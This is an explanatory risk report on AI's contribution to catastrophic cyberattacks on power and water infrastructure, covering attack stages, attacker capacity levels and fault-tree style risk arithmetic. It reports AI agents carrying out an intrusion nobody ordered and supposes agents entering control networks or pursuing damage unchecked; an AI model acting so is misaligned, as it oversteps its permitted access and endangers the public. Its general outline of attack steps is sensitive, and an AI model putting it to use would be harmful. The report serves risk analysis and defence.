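# AI as a contributing cause in catastrophic cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

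## Cyberattacks with physical consequences: the basic terms

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure is an attempt to disrupt electricity, water, transport or another essential service through the computers that run it. Most cyberattacks cause their victims to lose data or money, but a few have damaged or stopped physical equipment. For example, the malicious program Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI worry about a larger attack than any so far, one that cuts off power or water to tens of millions of people for days or weeks.

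An attack on that scale requires someone who wants to cause it and can get into the right networks, understand the machinery they control, get past the protections, and keep the damage going while engineers try to repair it. AI models already help with some of this, such as finding software flaws and writing malicious code. To judge AI's contribution to the risk, we need to estimate how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when AI helps with only one of these steps.

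AI help with a step of an attack that attackers seldom fail at does little to raise their chance of success, but help with a step that has stopped nearly everyone so far could raise it a lot, provided that no other step then stops them.

### Office computers and control computers

A power or water company runs two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles information, such as email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how OT works in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

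The basic unit of an industrial control system is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as pressure. A controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor) adjusts the process. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that switches pumps, valves, breakers and similar equipment. Pipelines, water networks and power lines cover too much ground for local controllers alone, so their operators add a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. It gathers readings from distant sites into one control centre, shows them on the operators' screens and sends the operators' commands back to the sites. The incidents that NIST asks operators to prepare for include unauthorised changes to those commands and false readings on those screens. False readings can hide an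 attack or lead the staff to take the wrong action themselves.

An office computer lasts three to five years, while NIST puts the life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Office computers can be updated and restarted at almost any time, but many industrial processes run continuously, so operators have to test each software update thoroughly and schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Known flaws stay unpatched in the meantime. But OT is also unfamiliar to intruders who learned their skills on office networks. Much of it uses proprietary protocols and custom software, and working out what a command will do to the physical process often takes both a control engineer and an expert in that process.

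OT systems used to stand alone. Companies have since connected many of them to their office networks to share business data and allow remote maintenance, so an intruder in the office network may now be able to reach the plant's systems. NIST recommends separating the two networks with firewalls, gateways that let data flow in only one direction, and a buffer zone that prevents traffic from passing directly between them. It also recommends separate user accounts for each network.

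Some plants, typically refineries, chemical plants and nuclear facilities, also have a safety instrumented system, which uses its own sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in the controls could not disable it. An attacker who wants to cause an explosion rather than a shutdown then has to defeat both systems. Some newer designs let the two exchange data or combine them in one device, which is useful to operators but gives up part of that separation. NIST also cautions that backup components, which protect SCADA systems well against ordinary faults, may not be enough against a deliberate attack, since a spare with the same flaw as the original can fail in the same way.

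### From a breach to a catastrophe

This report distinguishes three outcomes of a cyberattack. In a breach, an attacker gets into a system without permission, perhaps to copy data or to wait, but the equipment keeps running normally. In a physical disruption, the attacker makes equipment stop or misbehave. A catastrophe is a physical disruption so wide or so long that it does damage on a national scale.

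In a recent example of disruption, Caracas lost power before dawn on 3 January 2026 as US special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) attributes the blackout to manipulated control systems, not to bombed towers or cut lines. If that account is right, a leading military power used a cyberattack to black out a capital in support of a raid, which is serious but well short of what risk analysts mean by a catastrophe. The United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its own grid as of March 2026, according to McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026), although a senior energy official told him that the exposure was growing.

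Analysts usually define a catastrophic cyberattack by its economic damage, often with a threshold of 10 billion or 100 billion dollars. Both figures appear in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which Matthew van der Merwe wrote in 2026 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. John Halstead, a research fellow at GovAI, says in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that NotPetya, a self-spreading program released in 2017, did about 10 billion dollars of damage and may be the costliest cyberattack in history. No cyberattack has reached 100 billion dollars. Van der Merwe estimates that an attack on the grid would do so only if it cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, some ten thousand times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record.

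These figures are convenient, but they do not measure physical harm. An attack can cost 10 billion dollars without damaging machinery, as NotPetya did by destroying data on company computers. Ordinary cybercrime can also meet the higher threshold. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime, including extra spending on defence, at about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 billion to 1 trillion. On the central estimate, a 20% rise would add 100 billion dollars in a year through many separate frauds and thefts, without causing a blackout. A dollar threshold therefore needs a second condition, such as a single event or a physical effect, to identify the disasters that people have in mind.

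Measuring an attack by its financial losses also leaves out some of the harm. Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge studied an imagined attack on the north-eastern US grid, and Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* lists deaths and interrupted water supplies among its effects, beside economic losses of up to a trillion dollars. The dollar total does not show how many people died, and an attack on one town's water could kill people while causing little economic loss. Estimates of repair costs and lost output would also not cover the risk of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and a technology entrepreneur, argues that AI may make attacks harder to trace, and that uncertainty about the culprit raises the risk of escalation between great powers.

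### Describing attackers and what AI adds

Who could carry out an attack matters as much as its effects. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, rates attackers' operational capacity (OC) on a five-level scale. The table condenses the definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full.

| Level | Roughly equivalent to | Time and maximum budget | Example |
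|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, $1 million | A well-known criminal group; a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and state support | A year, $10 million | A leading state-sponsored group |
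| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, with state support | Years, $1 billion | A top-priority operation of one of the most capable states |

The OC levels describe operations, and one attacker can run operations at several levels. According to RAND's definitions, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

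RAND devised the scale for the theft of AI models from technology companies. Its descriptions of staff and money also apply to attacks on infrastructure, but its ratings of which methods succeed at which level do not, because RAND assumed the attacker was trying to steal from an average technology company. OC3 needs particular care because it groups criminal gangs with insiders, who have far fewer resources but already have access. At a power station, an insider may also know how the plant behaves, which an outside gang would have to learn.

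Three more terms describe what AI contributes. The first, a link, is a condition that must hold for the catastrophe to happen: a motive, a successful attack step, a failed defence or a slow recovery. Security analysts commonly classify an attacker's actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed aims and techniques, but links also include conditions other than those actions. For example, an operator who can run the plant by hand may prevent the catastrophe even after every attack step has succeeded.

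The baseline is the risk when attackers have no AI help, or only the help specified for comparison. Uplift is the increase over that baseline in an attacker's capability, the number of attempts or the expected harm. The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift a great deal. Suppose a lone OC2 hacker using a new AI model can do the work of an OC3 team. The uplift is a whole level if the baseline is no AI, but it may be slight if the baseline includes models the hacker could already download for free.

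The number of attempts belongs in the definition because it can raise the risk by itself. RAND rates the chance that a single operation succeeds, and points out that at least one success is more likely when there are many operations. AI could therefore increase the danger by adding attackers, even if it didn't make any one of them much better.

### Two opposed expectations

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to give many more people the power to cause this kind of damage. They write that only states and highly skilled operatives can currently carry out sophisticated sabotage of infrastructure, and that AI "could democratize this capability". They reason that automated hacking reduces the need for scarce experts, and that programs can search for flaws continuously and attack many targets at once. They also think infrastructure is unusually poorly defended. Defenders have to fix every flaw,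 because an attacker needs only one. The Chrome browser receives frequent updates, but control software may go unpatched for years or decades because the plant cannot stop, the developer has gone out of business or other equipment depends on the old version.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause devastation. It treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one. That claim is about pathogens, which spread by themselves after release. It applies to power grids only if the people who gain access to the technology can also carry out the rest of the attack. *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* (2026), a newsletter from Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, argues that a future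 AI able to attack infrastructure from start to finish without human help would amount to a new "superweapon", possibly easier to acquire than a nuclear one.

Sceptics expect AI to help least with the hardest parts of such an attack. One overlooked flaw may let an attacker into a network, but the attacker still has to use that access to cause lasting physical damage in many places. In the GovAI report, van der Merwe finds no single technical bottleneck in a 100-billion-dollar grid attack. The main obstacle seems to be coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. This supports the sceptics if AI is poor at that sort of coordination, which needs separate evidence.

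TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarises the International AI Safety Report from the start of 2026, which found that AI systems could help at several points in an attack but lost track of their progress over long sequences and failed to recover from simple errors. That finding soon became outdated. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an incident also covered in the Center for AI Safety newsletter. Because Hugging Face doesn't operate industrial equipment, the incident is evidence about the IT part of the chain and leaves open whether AI agents could carry out the OT part.

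Other sceptics cite history. Halstead told Transformer that the damage from past cyberattacks does not look very large in the grand scheme of things. In *Lights Out*, which compares cyberattacks with hurricanes, Johansmeyer (2025) accepts that people fear a hostile blackout but doubts that the risk is real. The historical record is a reasonable baseline, but it is weaker evidence about what attackers will do with capable AI, because it was compiled mostly before they had it.

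In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) accepts much of the sceptics' diagnosis but still expects the danger to grow. He agrees that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects, and he thinks this is because attackers could not predict the results with confidence, secrecy rules got in their way, and they could not assemble enough experts. He considers the shortage of experts the most important reason and expects AI agents to relieve it. Much of his disagreement with the sceptics is about whether a group of AI agents can do the work of the large and varied teams at the top of RAND's scale.

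The dispute is different for states, since the most capable of them may already have those teams. Van der Merwe thinks fear of retaliation or escalation restrains them outside active conflicts, so the effect of giving them better tools is unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to weaken that restraint as well, because an attacker who counts on staying anonymous has less reason to fear a response.

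## What an infrastructure attack requires and where AI could help

Whether AI agents could replace a large team of attackers depends on what the team has to do. Someone must first want a catastrophe enough to attempt one, then choose a target. The attackers must enter the operator's office network, cross into the control network and learn how the physical process works. They must then cause harm despite the safety systems, do so at many sites at once, and keep the harm going while engineers work to repair it. An attack on a single dam could skip hitting many sites, but a week-long regional blackout probably needs all eight steps.

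### Kill chains and catalogues

In 2011 three analysts at Lockheed Martin, a US arms manufacturer, published the Cyber Kill Chain, a list of the seven stages of an intrusion. They adapted the idea from the military, where a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. In the cyber version, the attacker researches the target, prepares a malicious file or program, delivers it, uses a weakness to run it, sets up lasting access, opens a channel for sending commands and finally pursues the original aim, such as stealing data. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses these stages.

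Damaging machinery takes more work than stealing data. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) therefore divides an industrial attack into two stages. Stage 1 resembles espionage: the attackers get in, stay hidden and collect information about the plant. In Stage 2 they use that information to develop an attack specific to the plant, test it on similar equipment and carry it out. A long time may pass between the two stages. Assante and Lee think the extra length favours defenders, who get more chances to notice the attackers and make the attack harder.

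The other common scheme is MITRE ATT&CK, which lists 14 aims that attackers pursue in office networks. MITRE released a separate version for industrial control systems in January 2020 (MITRE, 2020). Its aims include two that the office version lacks. "Inhibit response function" means preventing safety systems and operators from responding to a dangerous state, and "impair process control" covers manipulating or disabling the control of the machinery. Analysts need both versions because industrial systems often rely on ordinary office technology, as the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE explains in *The MITRE matrix*.

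Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, based their risk models on ATT&CK rather than the kill chain because its longer list of aims fits both simple attacks and elaborate state operations. They point out that attackers may pursue the aims in a different order, repeat some and skip others. They also left out any aim whose failure would not stop the attack, which is a good test of whether an aim is a link in the chain. But they used the 14 aims from the version of ATT&CK for office networks even when they modelled attacks on infrastructure, so their models have no separate step for defeating a plant's safety systems. Neither ATT&CK nor the kill chain covers the decision to attack or the repairs afterwards.

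### Getting as far as the control network

Few attackers have both the wish and the ability to cause a catastrophe. Lohn (2025) writes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that states have some of the most advanced capabilities. But the most capable states also have reason to fear retaliation. Criminals usually want money. Terrorists do want destruction but have so far had little technical skill. FAS (2026), a US science policy organisation, describes how AI could raise the risk by pairing existing malicious intent with greater capability. For states, the main obstacle is fear of retaliation, which AI mostly leaves unchanged.

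A language model can help attackers choose a target by combining public documents and manufacturers' manuals into a profile of a plant before they touch its network. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) claims that reconnaissance that used to take weeks now takes an afternoon. The paper gives no measurement, but the claim is plausible because most of the work is reading. Choosing the combination of sites whose loss would bring down a whole region's supply is harder, because it requires an analysis of the grid, and some of the necessary data may not be public.

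AI most clearly helps attackers enter the office network. Rodriguez and colleagues studied over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and found examples at every stage of the kill chain, from researching targets to writing scripts and deceptive messages. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 226 sources for Australia's national science agency, concludes that AI lowers the expertise required at many stages. Attackers still need access to the target, and they have to check the AI's work and judge how to proceed. The review's literature search ended in January 2026, so it may understate what newer models can do.

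Many infrastructure operators were vulnerable to simple methods before attackers had AI. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Doc McConnell, a former US cybersecurity official who now works for a security company, says that many attacks on operational technology (OT) have needed nothing novel, and that AI lets attackers carry out more of them, faster. If he is right, AI will increase the number of break-ins at weakly defended utilities more than it increases the chance that any one attempt succeeds, which may have been high already.

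Crossing into the control network is harder, at least if the operator has separated the two networks well. The intruder then has to pass several layers of systems and sensors, and the defenders may notice at any of them. AI can help map the network and find a route; an intruder at a Mexican water utility used Anthropic's Claude for part of this work in January 2026. It is much less useful against a gateway that physically lets data out but not in. Harmful commands often look like ordinary engineering work, as Ghanem points out, and only their timing and context reveal them, so an intruder also has to know the plant's routines to stay hidden. Operators who connect control equipment directly to the internet lose most of this protection.

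### From access to lasting damage

An intruder who reaches the controls still needs to know what they do. Assante and Lee write that attackers who want a significant physical effect have to know the process, the engineers' design decisions and the safety system intimately. Much of this information is stored on the office network, which the intruders have already entered. Interpreting it used to take engineers with rare expertise. AI can read and explain the documents, but sceptics doubt that documents are enough.

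The difficulty of the next step depends on the effect the attackers want. Assante and Lee rank making a control system unavailable as easiest, manipulating the process in a planned way as harder, and keeping the option of attacking again as hardest. Attackers who want to destroy equipment also have to stop the safety systems and the staff from intervening. They need to rehearse on equipment that closely matches the target's, because a method that works on one configuration may do nothing on another. Buying such equipment costs money and can attract attention, and Assante and Lee suggest that governments watch for unusual purchases.

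AI could shorten the design work. It might also help attackers build a simulation of the plant to replace some of the rehearsal, but they could not check the simulation against the real plant without risking discovery. The financial savings are highly uncertain, since Lohn cites estimates of the cost of offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million.

A large attack would also have to reach many sites. The continental United States has more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. Attackers would not need to disable most of them, but van der Merwe's 100-billion-dollar scenario still involves dozens to hundreds of targets. Equipment and layout differ between sites, so attackers cannot simply reuse what worked at the first. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that some systems have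 only a dozen examples in the world. Attackers used to have little reason to study anything so rare, but he thinks that with a language model the effort now comes to three dollars and three minutes. His figure is rhetorical and refers to analysing one piece of technology, not to preparing and rehearsing an attack on a plant. Still, if AI does let attackers do one-off work with little time and money, it would help them most with attacks on many sites, because they have to repeat the work at each one.

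Running capable agents against hundreds of sites would also take computing power. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber operations, notes that the most powerful AI needs a lot of it, but expects this to hurt defenders more, since they have to protect everything while attackers can concentrate their computing power on the part they choose to attack.

The more sites intruders enter, the harder it is for them to stay hidden. Suppose each site's operator has a 2% chance of discovering them before the planned date. If there are 100 sites and discoveries are independent, the chance that no operator finds them is about 13%. One discovery would not necessarily end the operation, but it would if the operator warned the others in time and they knew what to look for.

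Once the power fails, the attack is no longer secret, and operators can disconnect systems or run equipment by hand. GovAI analysed two ways attackers could make a blackout last, which are physically damaging critical equipment and triggering a cascading failure and then sustaining it. Physical damage lasts until replacements are found and installed, and the attackers need no further access. Sustaining a failure by interfering with the recovery requires access that the defenders are by then trying to cut off. AI agents could make that harder for the defenders if they react faster than people, but they cannot control equipment that engineers have disconnected.

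The table rates what AI could do about the barriers at each step. Nobody has measured most of these effects in real plants, so the ratings are judgements.

| Step | Main barriers | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to attack | Lack of motive; fear of retaliation | Mostly leave them | Deterrence of states, unless they expect to stay anonymous |
| Choosing a target | Time, knowledge | Largely remove them for one site; reduce them for a set of sites | Analysis of a whole grid from incomplete data |
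| Entering the office network | Skilled labour, time | Reduce them greatly | Well-defended operators |
| Crossing into the control network | Knowledge, secrecy, network separation | Reduce them | Gateways that pass data in one direction only |
| Understanding the process | Knowledge, scarce engineers | Reduce them, by a disputed amount | What the staff know and have not written down |
| Causing an effect despite safety systems | Knowledge, money, equipment for rehearsal | Reduce the design work; leave much of the rehearsal | Separate safety systems; uncertain results |
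| Acting at many sites at once | Skilled labour, coordination, secrecy | Perhaps reduce the labour greatly | More chances of discovery |
| Outlasting repair | Loss of access; manual operation | Mostly leave them | Crews, spare parts and disconnected equipment |

Making one step of an attack easier may not lead to more attacks. In Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, a step limits the rate of attacks if it gets steeply harder the more often attackers do it, as when they run out of vulnerable companies. The institute expects an advance in AI to increase attacks significantly if it helps with every such step, if more attacks would not provoke a strong reaction such as retaliation, and if defenders gain less from it than attackers do. By this reasoning, easier break-ins alone would produce more breaches but few extra catastrophes. The institute worked out its method for phishing and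 for attacks that flood websites with traffic, but has not published its analysis of infrastructure. The reasoning seems to apply to infrastructure too, although a catastrophic attack has never happened, so nobody can observe the normal rate.

### How much of a plant's behaviour is in writing

The people who run a plant have knowledge that no manual contains, which may include which alarm goes off every week for no good reason, how a pump has behaved since its last repair, or which readings to distrust. Sceptics can argue that this tacit knowledge limits what AI contributes to the physical half of an attack, because a language model cannot use knowledge that nobody has written down. Thapa and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view. They accept that some techniques for attacking office computers may carry over to control systems, but say that using them effectively still depends on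 understanding the process, its safety constraints and the engineering of the particular site. They think AI can reduce the work needed to overcome these barriers but does not remove them.

Attackers can, however, get much of this knowledge in other ways. Manuals explain how the equipment works in general, and documents stolen from the operator can show how its engineers configured it. Intruders who have reached the control network can also watch the process run and correct their understanding of it. Harry Thomas, founder of the OT security company Frenos, told Alspach that AI gives attackers knowledge they might once have had to learn directly from an engineer. Ghanem suggests that the attacker's initial understanding of a plant may be more accurate than the defender's, which is conceivable where the operator has kept poor records.

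Live feedback seems the weakest part of this reply. Intruders who only watch will see the plant in normal operation, but an attack would push it into a state it has rarely or never been in. They would have to experiment to learn how it behaves in that state, and Assante and Lee expect only attackers with a very low opinion of the defenders to experiment on a running plant.

How much attackers need to know also depends on their goal. Samuel Linares of the consultancy Accenture told Alspach that the new models can guide even someone who knows nothing about OT into doing "very dangerous things". That may well be true, but a novice can do something dangerous without being able to predict the result. Attackers who plan to make many plants fail on the same day need predictable results. The need for tacit knowledge therefore protects a plant better against planned destruction than against a crude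 shutdown.

Linares, Thomas and Wieczorek all work for companies that sell security services, and neither they nor the sceptics offer any measurements. The dispute would narrow if someone tested how well people using AI, but with no experience of a given plant, could predict how it would respond to unusual commands.

### How lower barriers turn into higher risk

If AI lowers some of these barriers, the most obvious result is that more people can attack, which Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift. AI provides this uplift by helping with the steps that demand knowledge, and it matters most for people who already want to cause destruction but lack the skill.

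AI may also let each attacker make more attempts, because each attempt takes less time and labour. Rodriguez and colleagues call this gain in speed and scale "throughput uplift". In early 2025 they judged that AI mainly helped attackers in this way, although models have improved a great deal since. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, and call the increase in the product "volume uplift". In their models, attempts per attacker never contributed most to the added risk. The paper's reasons are that more attempts raise the risk of detection by the police, and that attackers lack the infrastructure to run more operations.

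AI may also make an attempt more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues define efficacy uplift as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, so a rise from 1% to 2% is an uplift of two. This figure can be misleading if AI changes who is attacking. Suppose ten skilled groups each make one attempt a year with a 2% chance of success, and AI then brings in 100 novices who each make one attempt a year with a 0.1% chance. The average success rate falls from 2% to under 0.3%, but the expected number of successes rises by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 a year.

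Finally, attackers who used to settle for small targets may move to larger, better-defended ones, a shift that Murray and colleagues call target uplift. They have no formula for it, so they compared state-backed (OC4) attacks on small and large infrastructure facilities. With more capable AI, the number of attackers targeting large facilities grew relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks increased less at the large facilities. So AI might lead attackers to try large facilities before it enables them to succeed there.

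That result warrants considerable caution. The estimates for infrastructure came from a language model playing five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. The test scores used to represent AI's ability measured general hacking skills, not work on industrial equipment. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

In all of these cases a person decides to attack. An AI agent could also start an intrusion that nobody ordered, for instance to help it finish some other task. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders from the company. An unordered intrusion into a power company would belong under both deliberate attacks and loss of control, which researchers often treat as separate categories, as in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). It would also bypass the first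 step of the chain, a person's decision to attack, where fear of retaliation may have done much to protect infrastructure so far.

Assante and Lee wrote in 2015 that some control equipment is so sensitive that exploring its network can disrupt it. Spies who want only information may therefore cause an outage by accident, and the victim's government may mistake it for a deliberate attack. An AI agent that entered a control network without being directed to could have the same effect.

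*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classifies incidents by severity and persistence, and calls those that do some harm but fall short of an economic threshold "deviations". An accidental outage at one plant would probably belong in that category. An accidental catastrophe seems much less likely, because damage on a national scale takes preparation for particular plants and coordinated action at many of them. To cause it, an AI agent would almost certainly have to pursue the damage as a goal, or as a means to one, for a long time without its operators stopping it.

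## Calculating the risk of a chain of steps and AI's share of it

AI may make one step of an attack much easier and leave the next as hard as before. The effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how the steps combine and how often attackers fail at each today. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to know the probability of a kind of accident that had never happened.

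### Methods from reactor safety

In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, where General Electric (GE) ran reactors that made plutonium for US weapons, proposed a way to estimate the chance of a disaster. The method treated a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts would study each event separately and then combine the results. Eight months later, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), GE realised that it could not get realistic probabilities this way. Its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, their data did not suit the method, and none of the statisticians or engineers knew both statistics and the reactors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same difficulties with AI: scenarios that cover only part of the danger, poor data, and very few experts who understand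 both AI and the field it might affect.

GE kept studying how often individual components and systems failed, hoping to combine the results into a complete model, but in 1964 its staff admitted they had not succeeded. The nuclear industry later adopted the fault tree, which engineers had used in developing the Minuteman missile. A fault tree starts from the outcome to be avoided and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Its branches meet at logic gates. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one. For example, a town loses water pressure if its main pump stops AND its backup pump stops, and the main pump stops if it breaks OR loses power. Engineers use the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the outcome.

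An event tree works forwards from one event, such as an intruder reaching a plant's control network, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. In this example, the tree branches first on whether staff notice the intruder, then on whether they manage to run the plant by hand. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team had to estimate the risk rather than measure it because none of the roughly 50 commercial plants in the United States had ever had an accident that released much radioactivity. They traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core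 and let the radioactivity escape. The study concluded that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than 100 nuclear plants were. It estimated that its nuclear probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the agency that commissioned the study, doubted that anyone had good enough data on failure rates. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how Rasmussen won him over in 1972 with a plan to calculate and add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of failures, although Hanauer remained uneasy. Critics attacked the result so fiercely that the Commission disavowed the executive summary, as NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 revived interest in the method, and US regulators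 now routinely use it, together with engineering judgement, to find weak points and decide where to spend money on safety. The poor reception of the early headline figures is a reason to treat any single number for the risk of a cyber catastrophe with suspicion.

An attack tree is a fault tree with an attacker's goal at the top. An analyst can't use past attackers' failure rates as confidently as an engineer uses those of pumps. Pumps break at random, but attackers look for the weakest route, try again after a failure and change their plans when defenders react.

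Bayesian networks can represent some of the ways steps depend on each other. Each node is an event or condition, and arrows show which nodes directly influence which others. Every node has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of the conditions that influence it. A node for the attacker's skill, for instance, can influence every step of the attack. Analysts can update the network when new evidence comes in. However, a step with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 estimates. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a basic network is poorly suited to modeling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

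### A formula and an invented example

If there is only one route to the catastrophe, the calculation is short:

Expected catastrophes a year = actors × attempts per actor a year × the product of each step's probability, given success at the earlier steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this structure and multiply the result by the damage from a successful attack to get an expected yearly loss. Their organisation, SaferAI, has used the method to build nine models of cyberattacks.

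The probability of each step has to be conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier steps. For example, the probability of crossing into the control network applies only to attackers who have already entered the office network, and they are probably more skilled than the average attacker who tried to enter it.

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of the real risk. Ten groups each make 0.5 attempts a year to cause a long regional blackout, for a total of five attempts a year. The probability of entering the office network is 0.6. For attackers who have completed every earlier step, the probability is 0.4 for crossing to the control systems, 0.2 for learning enough about the physical process, 0.1 for coordinating the attack across many sites, and 0.5 for causing an outage that outlasts the repair work.

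The product of the five probabilities is 0.0024. With five attempts a year, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.012 a year, or about one every 83 years. For events this rare, the expected number in a year is almost the same as the probability of at least one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a decade is about 11%.

If AI raises the probability of sufficient process knowledge from 0.2 to 0.6, the risk triples to 0.036 a year. Raising the probability of coordination from 0.1 to 0.3 instead has the same effect. If AI does both, the risk is 0.108 a year, or about one catastrophe every nine years, and the chance of at least one in a decade rises to about 66%.

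The absolute figures are less reliable than the ratio between the risk with AI and the risk without it. An analyst who set both of these probabilities three times too low at the start would get a baseline nine times too low, an error as large as the entire effect of AI in the example. But if the true probability of entry were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the risk would be half as large both with and without AI, and AI would still multiply it by nine. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about defences: two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage even when the same defence reduces it most in both.

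Murray and colleagues handle uncertain inputs by collecting a best guess and a plausible range for each number. They then draw many random combinations from those ranges (Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a spread of possible results. They warn that their version probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, because the ranges describe uncertainty about the average and leave out the variation between individual attacks. They recommend modelling extreme events separately, and a catastrophic attack on infrastructure is by definition an extreme event.

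### Dividing the increase between two kinds of help

In the example, help with process knowledge alone adds 0.024 catastrophes a year, and so does help with coordination alone. These increases sum to 0.048, but the two kinds of help together add 0.096. Half of that increase appears only when attackers have both kinds of help, so someone who tested the two capabilities separately and added up the results would miss it.

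The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, divides a joint gain by averaging over the orders in which the contributions could arrive. If help with process knowledge comes first, it adds 0.024. If it comes second, it adds 0.072, because it triples a risk that help with coordination has already tripled. The average is 0.048. Coordination gets the same share, and the two shares add up to the full 0.096. (Each share happens to equal the sum of the two separate gains, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.)

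Shapley shares divide responsibility consistently, but they are a poor guide to how much a safeguard would reduce risk. If an AI company stopped its model from helping with coordination, the risk would fall from 0.108 to 0.036. That reduction of 0.072 is 1.5 times coordination's Shapley share, and a company deciding whether to pay for the safeguard should use the reduction rather than the share.

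AI's contribution to the risk also depends on steps that AI does not change. Suppose better repair work halves the probability that the outage outlasts repair efforts, from 0.5 to 0.25. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 0.108 to 0.054 with AI and from 0.012 to 0.006 without it. The improvement therefore prevents nine times as many expected catastrophes when attackers have AI, even though AI does not make repairs harder. It also halves AI's marginal contribution, the difference between the two risks, from 0.096 to 0.048.

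### Which step matters most

In a pure chain, attackers need every step. If any step, such as entry or coordination, is impossible, there is no catastrophe. We therefore cannot rank the steps by importance according to whether attackers need them.

Reliability engineers use several importance measures to rank the parts of a system, and these carry over to attack steps:

- Birnbaum importance is the risk if the step always succeeds minus the risk if it never does.
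- Risk achievement worth is the risk if the step always succeeds, divided by the present risk.
- Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk if the step never succeeds.
- Fussell–Vesely importance is, roughly, the share of the total risk that comes from combinations of events that include the step.

In a pure chain, making any step impossible removes all the risk, so every step has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 100% and an infinite risk reduction worth. Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth differ from step to step. The table gives both for the invented example without AI. The third column is also the Birnbaum importance, because the risk is zero if a step never succeeds.

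| Step | Probability | Risk a year if it always succeeds | Largest possible multiplier | Risk a year if it never succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the office network | 0.6 | 0.020 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Crossing to control systems | 0.4 | 0.030 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Process knowledge | 0.2 | 0.060 | 5 | 0 |
| Coordination across sites | 0.1 | 0.120 | 10 | 0 |
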